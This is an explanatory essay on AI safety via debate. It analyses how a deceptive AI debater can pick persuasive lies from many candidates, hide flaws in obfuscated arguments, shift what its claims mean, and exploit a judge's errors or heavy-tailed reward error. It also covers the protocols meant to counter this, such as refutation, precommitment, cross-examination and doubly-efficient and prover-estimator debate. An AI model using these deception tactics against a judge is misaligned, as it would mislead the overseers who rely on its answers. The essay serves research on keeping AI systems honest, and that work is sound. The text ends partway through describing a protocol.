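If the truth's score rises from 2 to 3, the deceiver must search 17 times as many lies to keep the same chance of winning, and if it rises from 5 to 6, about 290 times as many. When the number of lies searched, N, is large, the best lie's score grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N). To double the value of this formula, the deceiver has to raise N to the fourth power, for example from 100 lies to 100 million. The formula is a little too high at moderate N, giving 3.5 for 513 lies when the typical best lie scores 3.

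This slow growth is less reassuring for long answers, because the number of possible answers increases exponentially with length. A deceiver who makes 22 yes-or-no choices while writing an answer has more than four million versions to pick from, enough for a better than even chance of beating a truth that scores 5. A research plan might involve a hundred such choices, which would give about 10^30 versions, and the best of them would score 11.8 by the formula. But the formula assumes that the lies are independent, and these versions would share most of their content.

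### Lies that resemble one another

If a deceiver's 500 lies are really 50 lies in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the judge, the deceiver has only 50 different lies to choose from. Against a truth that scores 3, the deceiver's chance of winning is then 6.5%, compared with 49% for 500 different lies.

Lies about the same question can also get similar scores because of how well the judge knows the subject. A judge who knows it badly may find almost any false answer plausible, while one who knows it well may find none plausible. Suppose half of the variance in the lies' scores is shared by all lies about the same question, and the other half is independent for each lie. With 513 lies and a truth that scores 3, the deceiver wins about 13% of debates, compared with half when the scores are fully independent.

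The 13% averages over very different questions. The deceiver wins 0.6% of the time on a question where the judge is no more gullible than usual, but 99.8% of the time on one where the part shared by all the lies is two standard deviations above its average. Resemblance between lies makes the judge harder to fool on most questions but almost sure to be fooled on a few. Trainers who looked only at the judge's overall accuracy could miss this, and those few questions might be the important ones.

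### Very persuasive lies

Under a normal distribution, extremely persuasive lies are extremely rare. Suppose instead that, above a score of 3, lies become eight times rarer each time the score doubles. One random lie in 740 still beats a truth that scores 3, so testing random lies against that truth couldn't distinguish the two distributions. But against a truth that scores 6, a deceiver needs only about 4,100 lies for an even chance that at least one wins, compared with 700 million under the normal distribution. The best lie's score also grows much faster, doubling each time the number of lies grows eightfold.

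*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar contrast for a single model that developers train on an imperfect reward, which is the sum of the true value and an error. The developers also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common precaution in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the error is heavy-tailed, which means roughly that huge errors are relatively likely, the model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while producing almost no more true value than it did originally. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the model that best balances reward against the penalty does produce more true value, and the increase can be arbitrarily large. Under some further conditions, the same contrast holds when one selects outputs with a high reward instead of training the model, which is closer to a deceiver choosing the best of N lies.

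The result is a reason to be careful about assuming a normal distribution by default, but it doesn't show which kind of error judges make. Finding out would require measuring how judges respond to the most persuasive lies a debater can find, which are rare in tests that use typical lies. Even light tails may not be enough to protect a debate judge, because the reassuring result also requires the error to be independent of the truth. The error isn't independent when the judge believes a common misconception, because the judge then overrates an answer due to the same mistake that makes it false.

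### Finding the lie

N in the calculation is the number of lies the deceiver has considered, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. Demski came to think this distinction matters a great deal. The post starts from "siren worlds", Stuart Armstrong's name for options that look excellent to a human evaluator but are terrible. Even a perfect model of a person's judgement wouldn't rule them out, because the person would misjudge them too. Training an AI system to criticise the options moves the problem to the criticisms, since the system may learn to produce a clever case against almost anything.

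Demski hoped that every bad argument has a flaw that someone can explain to the judge. But if good arguments also have convincing objections, as they might, the judge couldn't tell the two apart. In the discussion under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought debate has to assume that convincing dishonest replies can't always be found. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that dishonest replies are harder to find during training. Debate could then work even if, among all possible strings of text, there is a convincing reply to every statement, true or false.

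An honest debater might stay honest because it is bad at lying. Training changes a model in small steps. If a small step towards dishonesty produces clumsy lies that lose, the next steps will lead back towards honesty. To start winning by lying, the model would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step", as Demski put it. The model could therefore stay honest even if a skilled liar would beat any honest debater.

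Demski presented this as the strongest form of the idea but trusted debate somewhat less after spelling it out, because it would be hard to become confident in its assumptions. It also can't rely on equilibrium, because in a true equilibrium both debaters already know every plausible lie, so the effort of finding one can't protect the judge. Even outside equilibrium, finding a plausible lie may take little effort, because language models learn from text that contains many popular misconceptions, and a deceiver can start with those that people already believe.

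Some lies are also easier to tell than others. Demski proposed a scoring system in which a debater gains one point for an objection that seems decisive to the judge, and the opponent loses two. Demski roughly estimates that debaters will drift towards honesty if a convincing lie is more than twice as hard to produce as a true refutation, but notes that for this to work as a general argument, the easiest lie has to be twice as hard as the hardest true refutation. A high average difficulty isn't enough, because the deceiver can choose an easier lie.

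### Searching among true arguments

So far the true answer has had a fixed score, but an honest debater can also search for the best way to defend it. Suppose the honest side has K sound arguments, the deceiver has N unsound ones, and the judge's scores for both kinds follow the same normal distribution. Each of the N + K arguments is then equally likely to score highest, so the deceiver wins with probability N / (N + K). With 100 sound arguments against 10,000 unsound ones, the deceiver wins 99% of the time.

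Now suppose that being sound makes an argument more persuasive. In the same contest, the honest side needs an average advantage of about 1.35 points to have an even chance. If both sides have a hundred times as many arguments, so that 10,000 sound ones face a million unsound ones, the honest side needs only about 1.0. The deceiver still has a hundred times as many arguments as the honest side, but that ratio matters less as both sides search further, because the best arguments on each side become harder to improve on. If the truth has any fixed advantage, a wide enough search by both sides will favour the honest side.

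That conclusion depends on the scores being normally distributed. If an argument instead becomes eight times rarer whenever its score doubles, a deceiver with a hundred times as many arguments will typically find one about 4.6 times as persuasive as the honest side's best, however much both sides search. An advantage of a point or two would then hardly help the honest side.

In all of these versions, the judge scores each side once and then votes. Neither side replies to the other, so the deceiver can safely choose whichever false claim makes the best first impression. In a debate, the deceiver needs a false claim that still looks good after the honest side has replied, and there may be far fewer of those.

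## How refutation and commitment limit that choice

If the honest debater can refute every lie, and the judge recognises every refutation, it makes no difference whether the deceiver can choose from ten lies or ten million. The number of lies matters only if some of them would survive the debate. Let e be the probability that a lie escapes refutation. If N lies each escape independently with this probability, the chance that at least one does is

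1 − (1 − e)^N.

If e is 0.1%, the honest debater would beat a randomly chosen lie in 999 debates out of 1,000. But if the deceiver has 1,000 lies to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one would beat the honest debater, and with 10,000 lies the chance is over 99.99%. To keep that chance below 5%, the honest debater could lose to only about one lie in 20,000 when the deceiver has 1,000 to choose from, and one in 20 million when the deceiver has a million.

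A lie can succeed either because the opponent doesn't find the refutation or because the judge doesn't recognise it. If the opponent finds 99% of refutations and the judge recognises 99% of those, about 2% of lies succeed. A deceiver with 100 lies then has an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

The deceiver also has to know which false claim its opponent can't refute. When both debaters are copies of one model, this may not be hard, because the deceiver can try to refute each lie itself and keep one that it can't refute. In the discussion of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, a reader raised a related worry that a debater could run a long computation before the debate and lie about the result, and the opponent would have no time to repeat the computation. As a possible remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest showing each debater the other's activations, the numbers that the network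 computed while producing its earlier statements. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

The formula assumes that each lie escapes refutation independently of the others, which is too pessimistic when one method of refutation works against all of them.

### Catching every false total

Irving and colleagues give an example of such a method, in which the question is how many prime numbers there are below some large number. The judge can quickly check whether one number is prime, but can't check them all. Alice states a total and must then say how many primes are in each half of the range. Bob names the half he thinks she has miscounted, and Alice splits that half in the same way. They continue until one number is left, and the judge checks it.

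There are six primes from 0 to 15, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, the debate could go like this.

1. Alice says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The second count should be two, so Bob disputes it.
2. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and there are two from 12 to 15. The second count should be one, so Bob disputes it.
3. Alice says that one of 12 and 13 is prime, and one of 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second claim.
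4. Alice has to choose between 14 and 15, and says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice can't avoid losing by placing the error somewhere else. If her two counts don't add up to her total, the judge can see that by adding them. If they do add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, because two true counts would add up to the true total. The same method beats all 16 false totals she could have chosen. If she instead gives the true total, six, and keeps telling the truth, every count Bob can dispute is correct, and he loses.

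Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. The judge still has little to do, but Bob may need far more computation because he has to know which half is wrong. A debate over all the numbers below 10^100 would take 333 rounds, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10^50 steps. No computer could do that, so Bob would have to guess which half to dispute.

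### What unlimited debaters could settle

Prime counting is one case of a general theorem. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which the best play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. "Polynomial" means that the judge's running time and the debate's length are limited in the same way.

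The proof relies on a standard result about PSPACE. For any question q in this class, the answer is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where H is a quick check that accepts or rejects. In words, there is some x₀ such that for every x₁ there is some x₂, and so on, for which H accepts. This has the same structure as a debate in which Alice makes the statement x₀, Bob replies with x₁, Alice answers with x₂, and H is the judge. If the true answer is "yes", Alice always has a next statement that keeps her winning, whatever Bob has just put forward. If it is "no", Bob always has one. "For every x₁" covers every lie that Bob could tell, so e is zero and the number of lies is irrelevant.

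Each extra statement can let the judge settle more questions. With no statements, the judge can settle only questions it can answer alone. One statement from Alice adds questions where the judge can check a solution but couldn't find one, such as whether a large puzzle has a solution. A reply from Bob adds questions where the judge would need help to notice a flaw in Alice's solution.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. More recent theory describes the human's part separately. Li and colleagues, for instance, model human judgement as a black box that answers individual yes-or-no questions, and look for forms of debate that consult it as few times as possible.

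The judge may need to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a computation of about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the operation Bob disputes, one for the result Alice gave and two for the operation's inputs, which makes 23 in all. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any question a debate can settle efficiently can be settled by a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

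A longer argument therefore gives a deceiver more places to hide an error but adds little to the judge's work. Bob still has to find the error, and this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find are a separate problem.

Questions that involve chance are hard to settle by debate even when the debaters are unlimited. Irving and colleagues point out that the halving method also works for a simulation with many steps, as long as each step has only one correct result. If the steps include random noise, Alice can choose the noise to suit her answer. For example, if a simulated river floods in one year out of ten, Alice can report floods in ten years running. A flood in any single year is plausible, so Bob can't point to an impossible step, even though the whole run has a probability of one in ten billion. Trainers could make the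 random numbers part of the question, so that only one result is correct, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical debaters could learn to debate this way.

### Lies that need more lies

Nobody has proved that e is zero for ordinary-language debates, so the rules have to make lies hard to sustain. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues propose, one exposed flaw is enough to lose a debate, so each extra false claim adds to the deceiver's risk of losing. In competitive debating between people, a debater loses marks for leaving arguments unanswered, so a deceiver could gain by making more false claims than the honest side has time to refute.

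This rule can offset a wide choice of lies. Suppose a false answer needs three false statements to support it, and each has an independent 10% chance of going unrefuted. All three then go unrefuted 0.1% of the time, so a deceiver who can choose among 1,000 such answers has the same 63% chance as before of finding one that survives. If each answer needs six false statements, all six go unrefuted one time in a million, and the deceiver's chance falls to 0.1%.

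The calculation favours the honest side only if lies need support. A deceiver will look for answers that need very little, or whose supporting statements all depend on the same mistake by the judge, so that a judge who misses one will miss the others. The judge also has to apply the rule. Irving and colleagues worry that if Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. They would tell judges to punish misleading statements even when that leaves the original question unanswered.

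Commitments increase the number of lies a false answer needs. In the hidden-photograph game, Bob's claim that the picture showed a dog forced him to invent the blade of grass. He is also committed to any claim he leaves unchallenged. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by using his one pixel to reveal it. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can assume Alice is right about the colour.

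A debater can also commit to where an error is. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, more than 1,700 pages in. Calling it the first commits her to accepting everything before it, so when Bob shows that the lemma follows from earlier results, she can't start rejecting those results one after another. The dispute eventually narrows to a single inference, which a judge may be able to check without knowing what all the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that sounds logical but isn't.

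*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) models how arguments narrow the possible positions. A position assigns true or false to each proposition under debate, so three propositions give eight positions. The argument "p, therefore q" then permanently removes the two positions where p is true and q is false. With 20 propositions there are about a million positions, but a debater who has committed to the truth or falsity of ten propositions has only 1,024 left. A valid argument never removes the true position, so an honest debater who holds it never has to change position, but a deceiver may have to give up one false position after another.

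Handfield and colleagues' model also lets debaters accept some invalid arguments, which remove the true position. Further argument can then lead the debaters away from the truth, and in long debates, strategies that produce fewer arguments do better. If a deceiver made 20 invalid arguments and a judge accepted each with a probability of 5%, the true position would survive only 36% of the time. It would survive more often if the honest side could get bad arguments withdrawn. The model itself has no judge or deceivers. Its debaters want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, so it supports the point that commitments shrink the choice of positions better than it supports any prediction about who would win.

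Commitment can hurt honest debaters who make mistakes. *Thoughts on AI Safety via Debate*, a commentary on the 2018 paper, objects that Alice may realise during the debate that Hawaii is better than both Alaska and Bali. The rules don't let her switch, so Bali wins even though she knows of a better answer. Irving and colleagues accept that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue, but their interest is in debate after training, when both sides should already be using the best answers they can find. Alice's loss would teach her to start with Hawaii next time.

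A debater bound by commitment may also be tempted to defend an accidental misstatement. Irving and colleagues consider using a different pair of debaters at each step, so that no debater has a reason to defend an error made earlier on the same side. The judge would then have to decide who won each step, which may be harder than deciding who won the whole debate. Similarly, an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

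### Nine false digits

Irving and colleagues tested the effect of commitment in their experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They trained two neural networks in advance as judges, one to recognise digits from six random non-black pixels and the other from four. On random pixels, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

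In the debate, the honest player and the liar took turns revealing non-black pixels. Both chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that turn out well; neither was a trained model. They ran 10,000 trial continuations for each move and could check throughout exactly how the judge's network would react to any set of pixels.

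The experimenters compared two rules. Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. The liar could start by making a 5 look like a 6 and switch to an 8 if that seemed more promising. With precommitment, the liar named a false digit at the start, and the judge decided only whether the pixels looked more like that digit or the true one. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar needed to win only one.

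| Pixels revealed | Who moved first | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The search involves some luck, so the liar's best result out of nine games would reflect lucky games as well as good lies. To reduce this effect, the experimenters averaged three games for each lie. Without this correction, the honest player's averages with precommitment were 83.8% for four pixels and 87.7% for six.

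Under precommitment, the honest player knows which false digit it has to refute. It can reveal one set of pixels to show that a 5 isn't an 8 and a different set to show that it isn't a 6. Without precommitment, one set has to rule out all nine false digits. The judge also compares only two digits under precommitment, but that doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because for any fixed set of pixels, the true digit beats each of the nine false ones exactly when it has the highest score of all ten.

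Precommitment also made the last move less important. Without it, moving second, and so having the last move, raised the honest player's win rate by 17 percentage points with four pixels and 14 points with six. With precommitment, the difference was about three points in both cases.

The liar succeeded mostly with a few false digits. Irving and colleagues found it particularly easy to convince the judge that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. With six pixels and precommitment, the liar could win with at least one false digit on 11.1% of images. If only one of the nine false digits worked on each of those images, a liar assigned one at random would have won about 1.2% of the time. An experiment that assigned lies at random could therefore have made the honest player look almost unbeatable.

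The results show that honesty can have an advantage even when the liar can choose among the false answers, but the game was much easier for the honest player than an ordinary debate would be. Neither player could lie about a pixel, and there were only nine false answers. The debaters knew more than the judge but didn't have to reason better. However, the rule that the honest player could reveal only non-black pixels may have helped the liar. Ink appears white in these images, so the honest player couldn't prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a black spot where an 8 would have ink.

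### When both sides can always reply

A debate about pixels ends when the players have used their turns, and the judge reacts to the result in a fixed way. In an ordinary debate, however, the deceiver can answer a refutation with another false argument. Demski and Shah disagreed about whether honesty can still be an equilibrium if the deceiver can always do this.

In an example from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill, and one AI system suggests buying a kitten. A second system objects that the person may have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten. The last speaker wins if each reply changes the judge's mind and the judge decides only at the end.

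A debater facing a true argument could then concede and lose, or make a false reply and have a 50% chance of getting the last word. Demski thought the debater would prefer to lie. Awarding a point for each successful objection, and taking one from its target, doesn't solve this. If there is a 10% chance that the debate ends before the opponent can answer, a false reply always gains one point and loses one 90% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.1. Demski's scoring system therefore takes two points from a defeated debater. The same reply then has an expected value of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the debater does better to concede.

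Shah pointed out that the larger penalty can also deter an honest debater from refuting a lie. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie, and the second expects any refutation to meet a convincing false reply unless the debate ends first. Refuting the lie then also has an expected value of −0.8, so the second debater concedes and the lie stands. Shah argued more generally that if every statement has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because true and false statements look the same to the judge. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post conceding that it gave little reason to prefer scoring that isn't zero-sum.

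They also came to agree that honesty can remain an equilibrium, but possibly a very weak one. If both debaters choose their answers at the same time and both tell the truth, each wins half the time. If one lies and whoever speaks last wins, each still wins half the time, so lying doesn't change a debater's chances.

This tie disappears if the arguments sometimes run out. Let g be the probability that the liar runs out of convincing replies, and h the probability that the honest debater does. If neither does, each has an even chance of getting the last word. The liar then wins with probability

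h + (1 − g − h)/2 = (1 + h − g)/2.

If the deceiver runs out of replies in 20% of debates, the honest side runs out in 10%, and they split the rest evenly, the deceiver wins 45% of the time and would do better to tell the truth. So honesty can be the better strategy even if false replies don't run out in every debate, as long as they run out more often than true ones. But the deceiver can choose the lie, and will look for one where the honest side runs out often and the deceiver rarely does. With a lie where the honest side runs out in 30% of debates and the deceiver in 10%, the deceiver wins 60% of the time.

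How often the replies run out depends partly on the rules. Shah's argument for honesty assumes that a true answer rests on a finite tree of claims, each of which the judge can check if the claims below it are correct. If the rules require the opponent to dispute one particular claim, the debate moves down the tree and eventually reaches a claim the judge can check directly, as in prime counting.

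Demski replied that an opponent may be able to avoid disputing anything in particular. For example, Alice argues that 2 + 2 is 4 because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. Bob argues that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, and 3 is one more than 2. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, Bob says he can't tell, but his own argument shows that one of them must be. If she attacks his claim that 2 + 3 is 6, he can defend it by saying that 2 + 4 is 7, and continue like this until the debate ends. Demski accepted Shah's argument provided that the debate must follow Alice's claims. Shah thought the judge could instead follow both arguments, though this would take twice as much work.

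Some true arguments will be too long for any practical debate. Irving and colleagues would let a debater answer that the question can't be settled in the time available, as long as the debater can defend that answer too. For example, Alice might say that a board game will take more than 100 moves to decide. She then plays to delay the result while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown she was wrong.

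Trainers can also measure whether speaking last matters too much. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes their minds near the end, the debate isn't working. Holding every debate twice, with the speakers in the opposite order, would cancel the advantage of speaking last. But if the last speaker always won, each side would win once, and the judge still wouldn't know which was right.

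### The weakest of many honest estimates

An honest debater can make mistakes, and a critic can search for them just as a deceiver searches for a good lie. This matters most when an answer rests on many pieces of weak evidence. If one exposed flaw loses the debate, a debater who relies on 20 such pieces gives the opponent 20 chances to win. Irving and colleagues would therefore have debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

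In the discussion of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai argued that this doesn't fully protect the honest side. Alice has limited time, so some of her estimates will be wrong. If she is honest and well calibrated, she will be too confident about as often as too cautious. Bob can pick half of her estimates, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one she overstated most.

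To see how much this helps Bob, suppose Alice makes 20 estimates whose errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Bob studies ten of them closely enough to find their errors. On average, the most overstated of the ten is 7.7 points too high.

The judge could penalise only errors of more than ten points. Each estimate then has a 2.3% chance of being overstated by that much. Bob has a 21% chance of finding at least one such error among ten estimates, and a 68% chance among 50. This is the same as the escape calculation, but applied to the honest debater's mistakes instead of the deceiver's lies.

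Alice could defend herself by showing that she reasoned as well as anyone could in the time she had. Dai thought the judge would then need a theory of good reasoning with limited resources, which nobody has supplied. Alice could also point out that she was too cautious elsewhere, so that correcting all the errors would leave her answer unchanged. But she would have to find those other errors herself, and the judge would have to weigh all the errors together.

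Paul Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix the problem. One option was to train a model to predict the outcome of a debate about each point. The judge could then consider all of Alice's estimates, including those that were too cautious, instead of only the one Bob chose to attack.

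## False arguments too large to check, and rules designed to stop them

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he can work out which half of the range Alice has miscounted. If he couldn't, he might know that her total was wrong but be unable to prove it to the judge. Debate experiments at OpenAI suggested that a deceiver can deliberately put an honest opponent in this position on much more ordinary questions.

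The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One person defended the right answer, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them.

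At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, which let the dishonest one avoid the weak parts of the argument. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then changed the subject with a new question. Barnes and colleagues therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single disputed objection. The judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

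This made it harder to change the subject, but a debater could still change the meaning of a claim. An unfamiliar concept is hard to define in 250 characters, so the dishonest debater could make a vague claim early on and later give it whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument under attack.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to what came later. Suppose Bob says that the ice "takes up less room" after melting, and he needs this to include the air bubble to meet one objection but exclude it to meet another. If he settled on one meaning in advance, Alice can attack that meaning. If he didn't, separate copies of him will probably contradict each other, and Alice can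 quote the contradiction to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

In theory, cross-examination also lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle any question in NEXP rather than only those in PSPACE. NEXP includes questions with exponentially long solutions. Alice can't write such a solution down, but copies of her can answer questions about parts of it, and their answers will contradict each other unless they all describe the same solution.

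### Flaws that neither side can find

These rules help an honest debater who knows where to attack. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often keep the opponent from knowing this by making an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which only a few steps are false and neither debater knows which. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, but the honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they had been studying.

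These arguments are fairly easy to produce because the deceiver doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. The deceiver starts with a wrong answer and looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has an even chance of being true given that the answer is wrong. The deceiver then asserts that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. One of these assertions must be false, but nobody knows which, and the deceiver defends each of them in the same way.

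This kind of argument can be stated exactly in formal logic. Let F be a false statement that Alice wants to defend, and let A be a statement that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. Alice claims two things.

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Alice can split each claim again using another uncertain statement, which gives four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. If Bob has to choose which half to dispute in each round, he can only guess, so he reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,024.

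This gives a deceiver more to choose from than a list of false answers. The deceiver can break any one false answer down into smaller claims in many ways, and can look for a breakdown that makes the opponent's knowledge useless.

Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and a common form of encryption relies on such factors being too hard to find. An honest debater argues that the number has smaller prime factors, citing the test and a proof that it works. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor the number.

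### What the judge sees

The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake that is hard to find. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the obfuscated one.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge initially thinks it equally likely that all of them are correct or that exactly one is wrong. After checking 20 steps at random and finding no mistake, the judge should be only 50.5% confident that the argument is sound. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check 889 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that trainers who can do that much checking don't need a clever form of debate, because they can have both debaters write out their whole arguments and use a model trained to imitate a human to read every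 step.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than a failure to find factors. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The judge couldn't identify the dishonest ones by their length, because an honest argument for one question already had around 30 claims with less than half of it worked out. The honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% sure about the small claims at the end, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

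An expert may have good reasons to distrust an argument but be unable to explain them. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another won't, but can't turn that sense into steps a layperson can check. One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious thing to try, but expected the evidence in that debate to be the same kind of experience, which a layperson can't check.

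The rules of a debate must therefore specify whether an argument stands when nobody can point to a flaw in it. Accepting the argument lets dishonest debaters win with obfuscated arguments, but rejecting it lets a dishonest opponent defeat any long true argument by claiming to doubt it. Theorists therefore want rules that are both complete, meaning an honest debater with a true answer can win, and sound, meaning an honest opponent can defeat a false answer. Three sets of rules proposed since 2023 meet both conditions, but only for restricted kinds of argument.

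### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) restricts debaters to arguments they can write out in full. In the simplest version, Alice writes down all her work and the judge checks the one step that Bob disputes. This is how the judge read only 23 bits of the million-step computation.

If a problem takes T steps to solve, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to solve it and win the debate, which is not much more than it takes just to solve the problem. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. "Doubly-efficient" means that the method limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

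Obfuscation fails here because Bob can check everything Alice relies on. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below some very large X, she would have to write out a division for every candidate factor, and there could be more than 10^300 of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage has to be right, but paying a lawyer to read the whole contract for each training example would be expensive. Under these rules, the lawyer reads only the passage that Bob disputes.

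People also disagree with each other, so a second version treats a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to state what share of people would agree that the methods are flawed, say three-quarters. If Bob thinks this figure is wrong, he stops the debate and a sample of people judge the methods. Alice wins if the share who find them flawed is close enough to her figure.

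Alice could still cheat by choosing how each uncertain step turns out, as she could in the simulation of a flooding river. To prevent this, the debaters produce the random numbers together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two and drop the whole-number part of the sum. If they pick 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. If Alice puts the chance of a flood at 0.1, a result of 0.3 means no flood, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1. The result is random as long as at least one of them picks at random.

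The proof for this version assumes that small errors in the individual judgements don't change the final answer much: if every judgement's probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × ε, for some fixed K. An average over a population meets this condition with a small K, but whether an odd or even number of people would say "yes" doesn't, because one person can change the answer. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires tens of millions of samples, though a tighter proof might need far fewer. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of debates, so trainers would have to repeat each debate and take the majority result.

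When human judgement is consistent, the judge has little to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose later work produced the 23-bit example, define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read. They also show that the judge can't read much less. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the previous one, can look at fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must therefore sometimes read at least 20 bits. Choosing the bits at random could reduce this by only about three.

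Debate query complexity leaves out the work the debaters do, and this is the main limitation of doubly-efficient debate. The original hope was for two debaters to follow one path through an argument too large for anyone to write out, but doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument. If she has written a large computer program, she must document how and why each part works, and answer every plausible objection before Bob raises it. If she knows something she can't justify in an argument of manageable length, these rules don't help her.

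### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes back to exploring only one path, but makes Bob's job easier. He only has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find the flaw in her argument.

Barnes and Christiano had already found that debaters need to state probabilities and that win-or-lose verdicts work badly for judging them. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest figure is closer to the actual outcome 98% of the time. They instead scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities. In prover-estimator debate, the whole game depends on such scores.

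1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap. If they imply the opposite, she loses in proportion to it.
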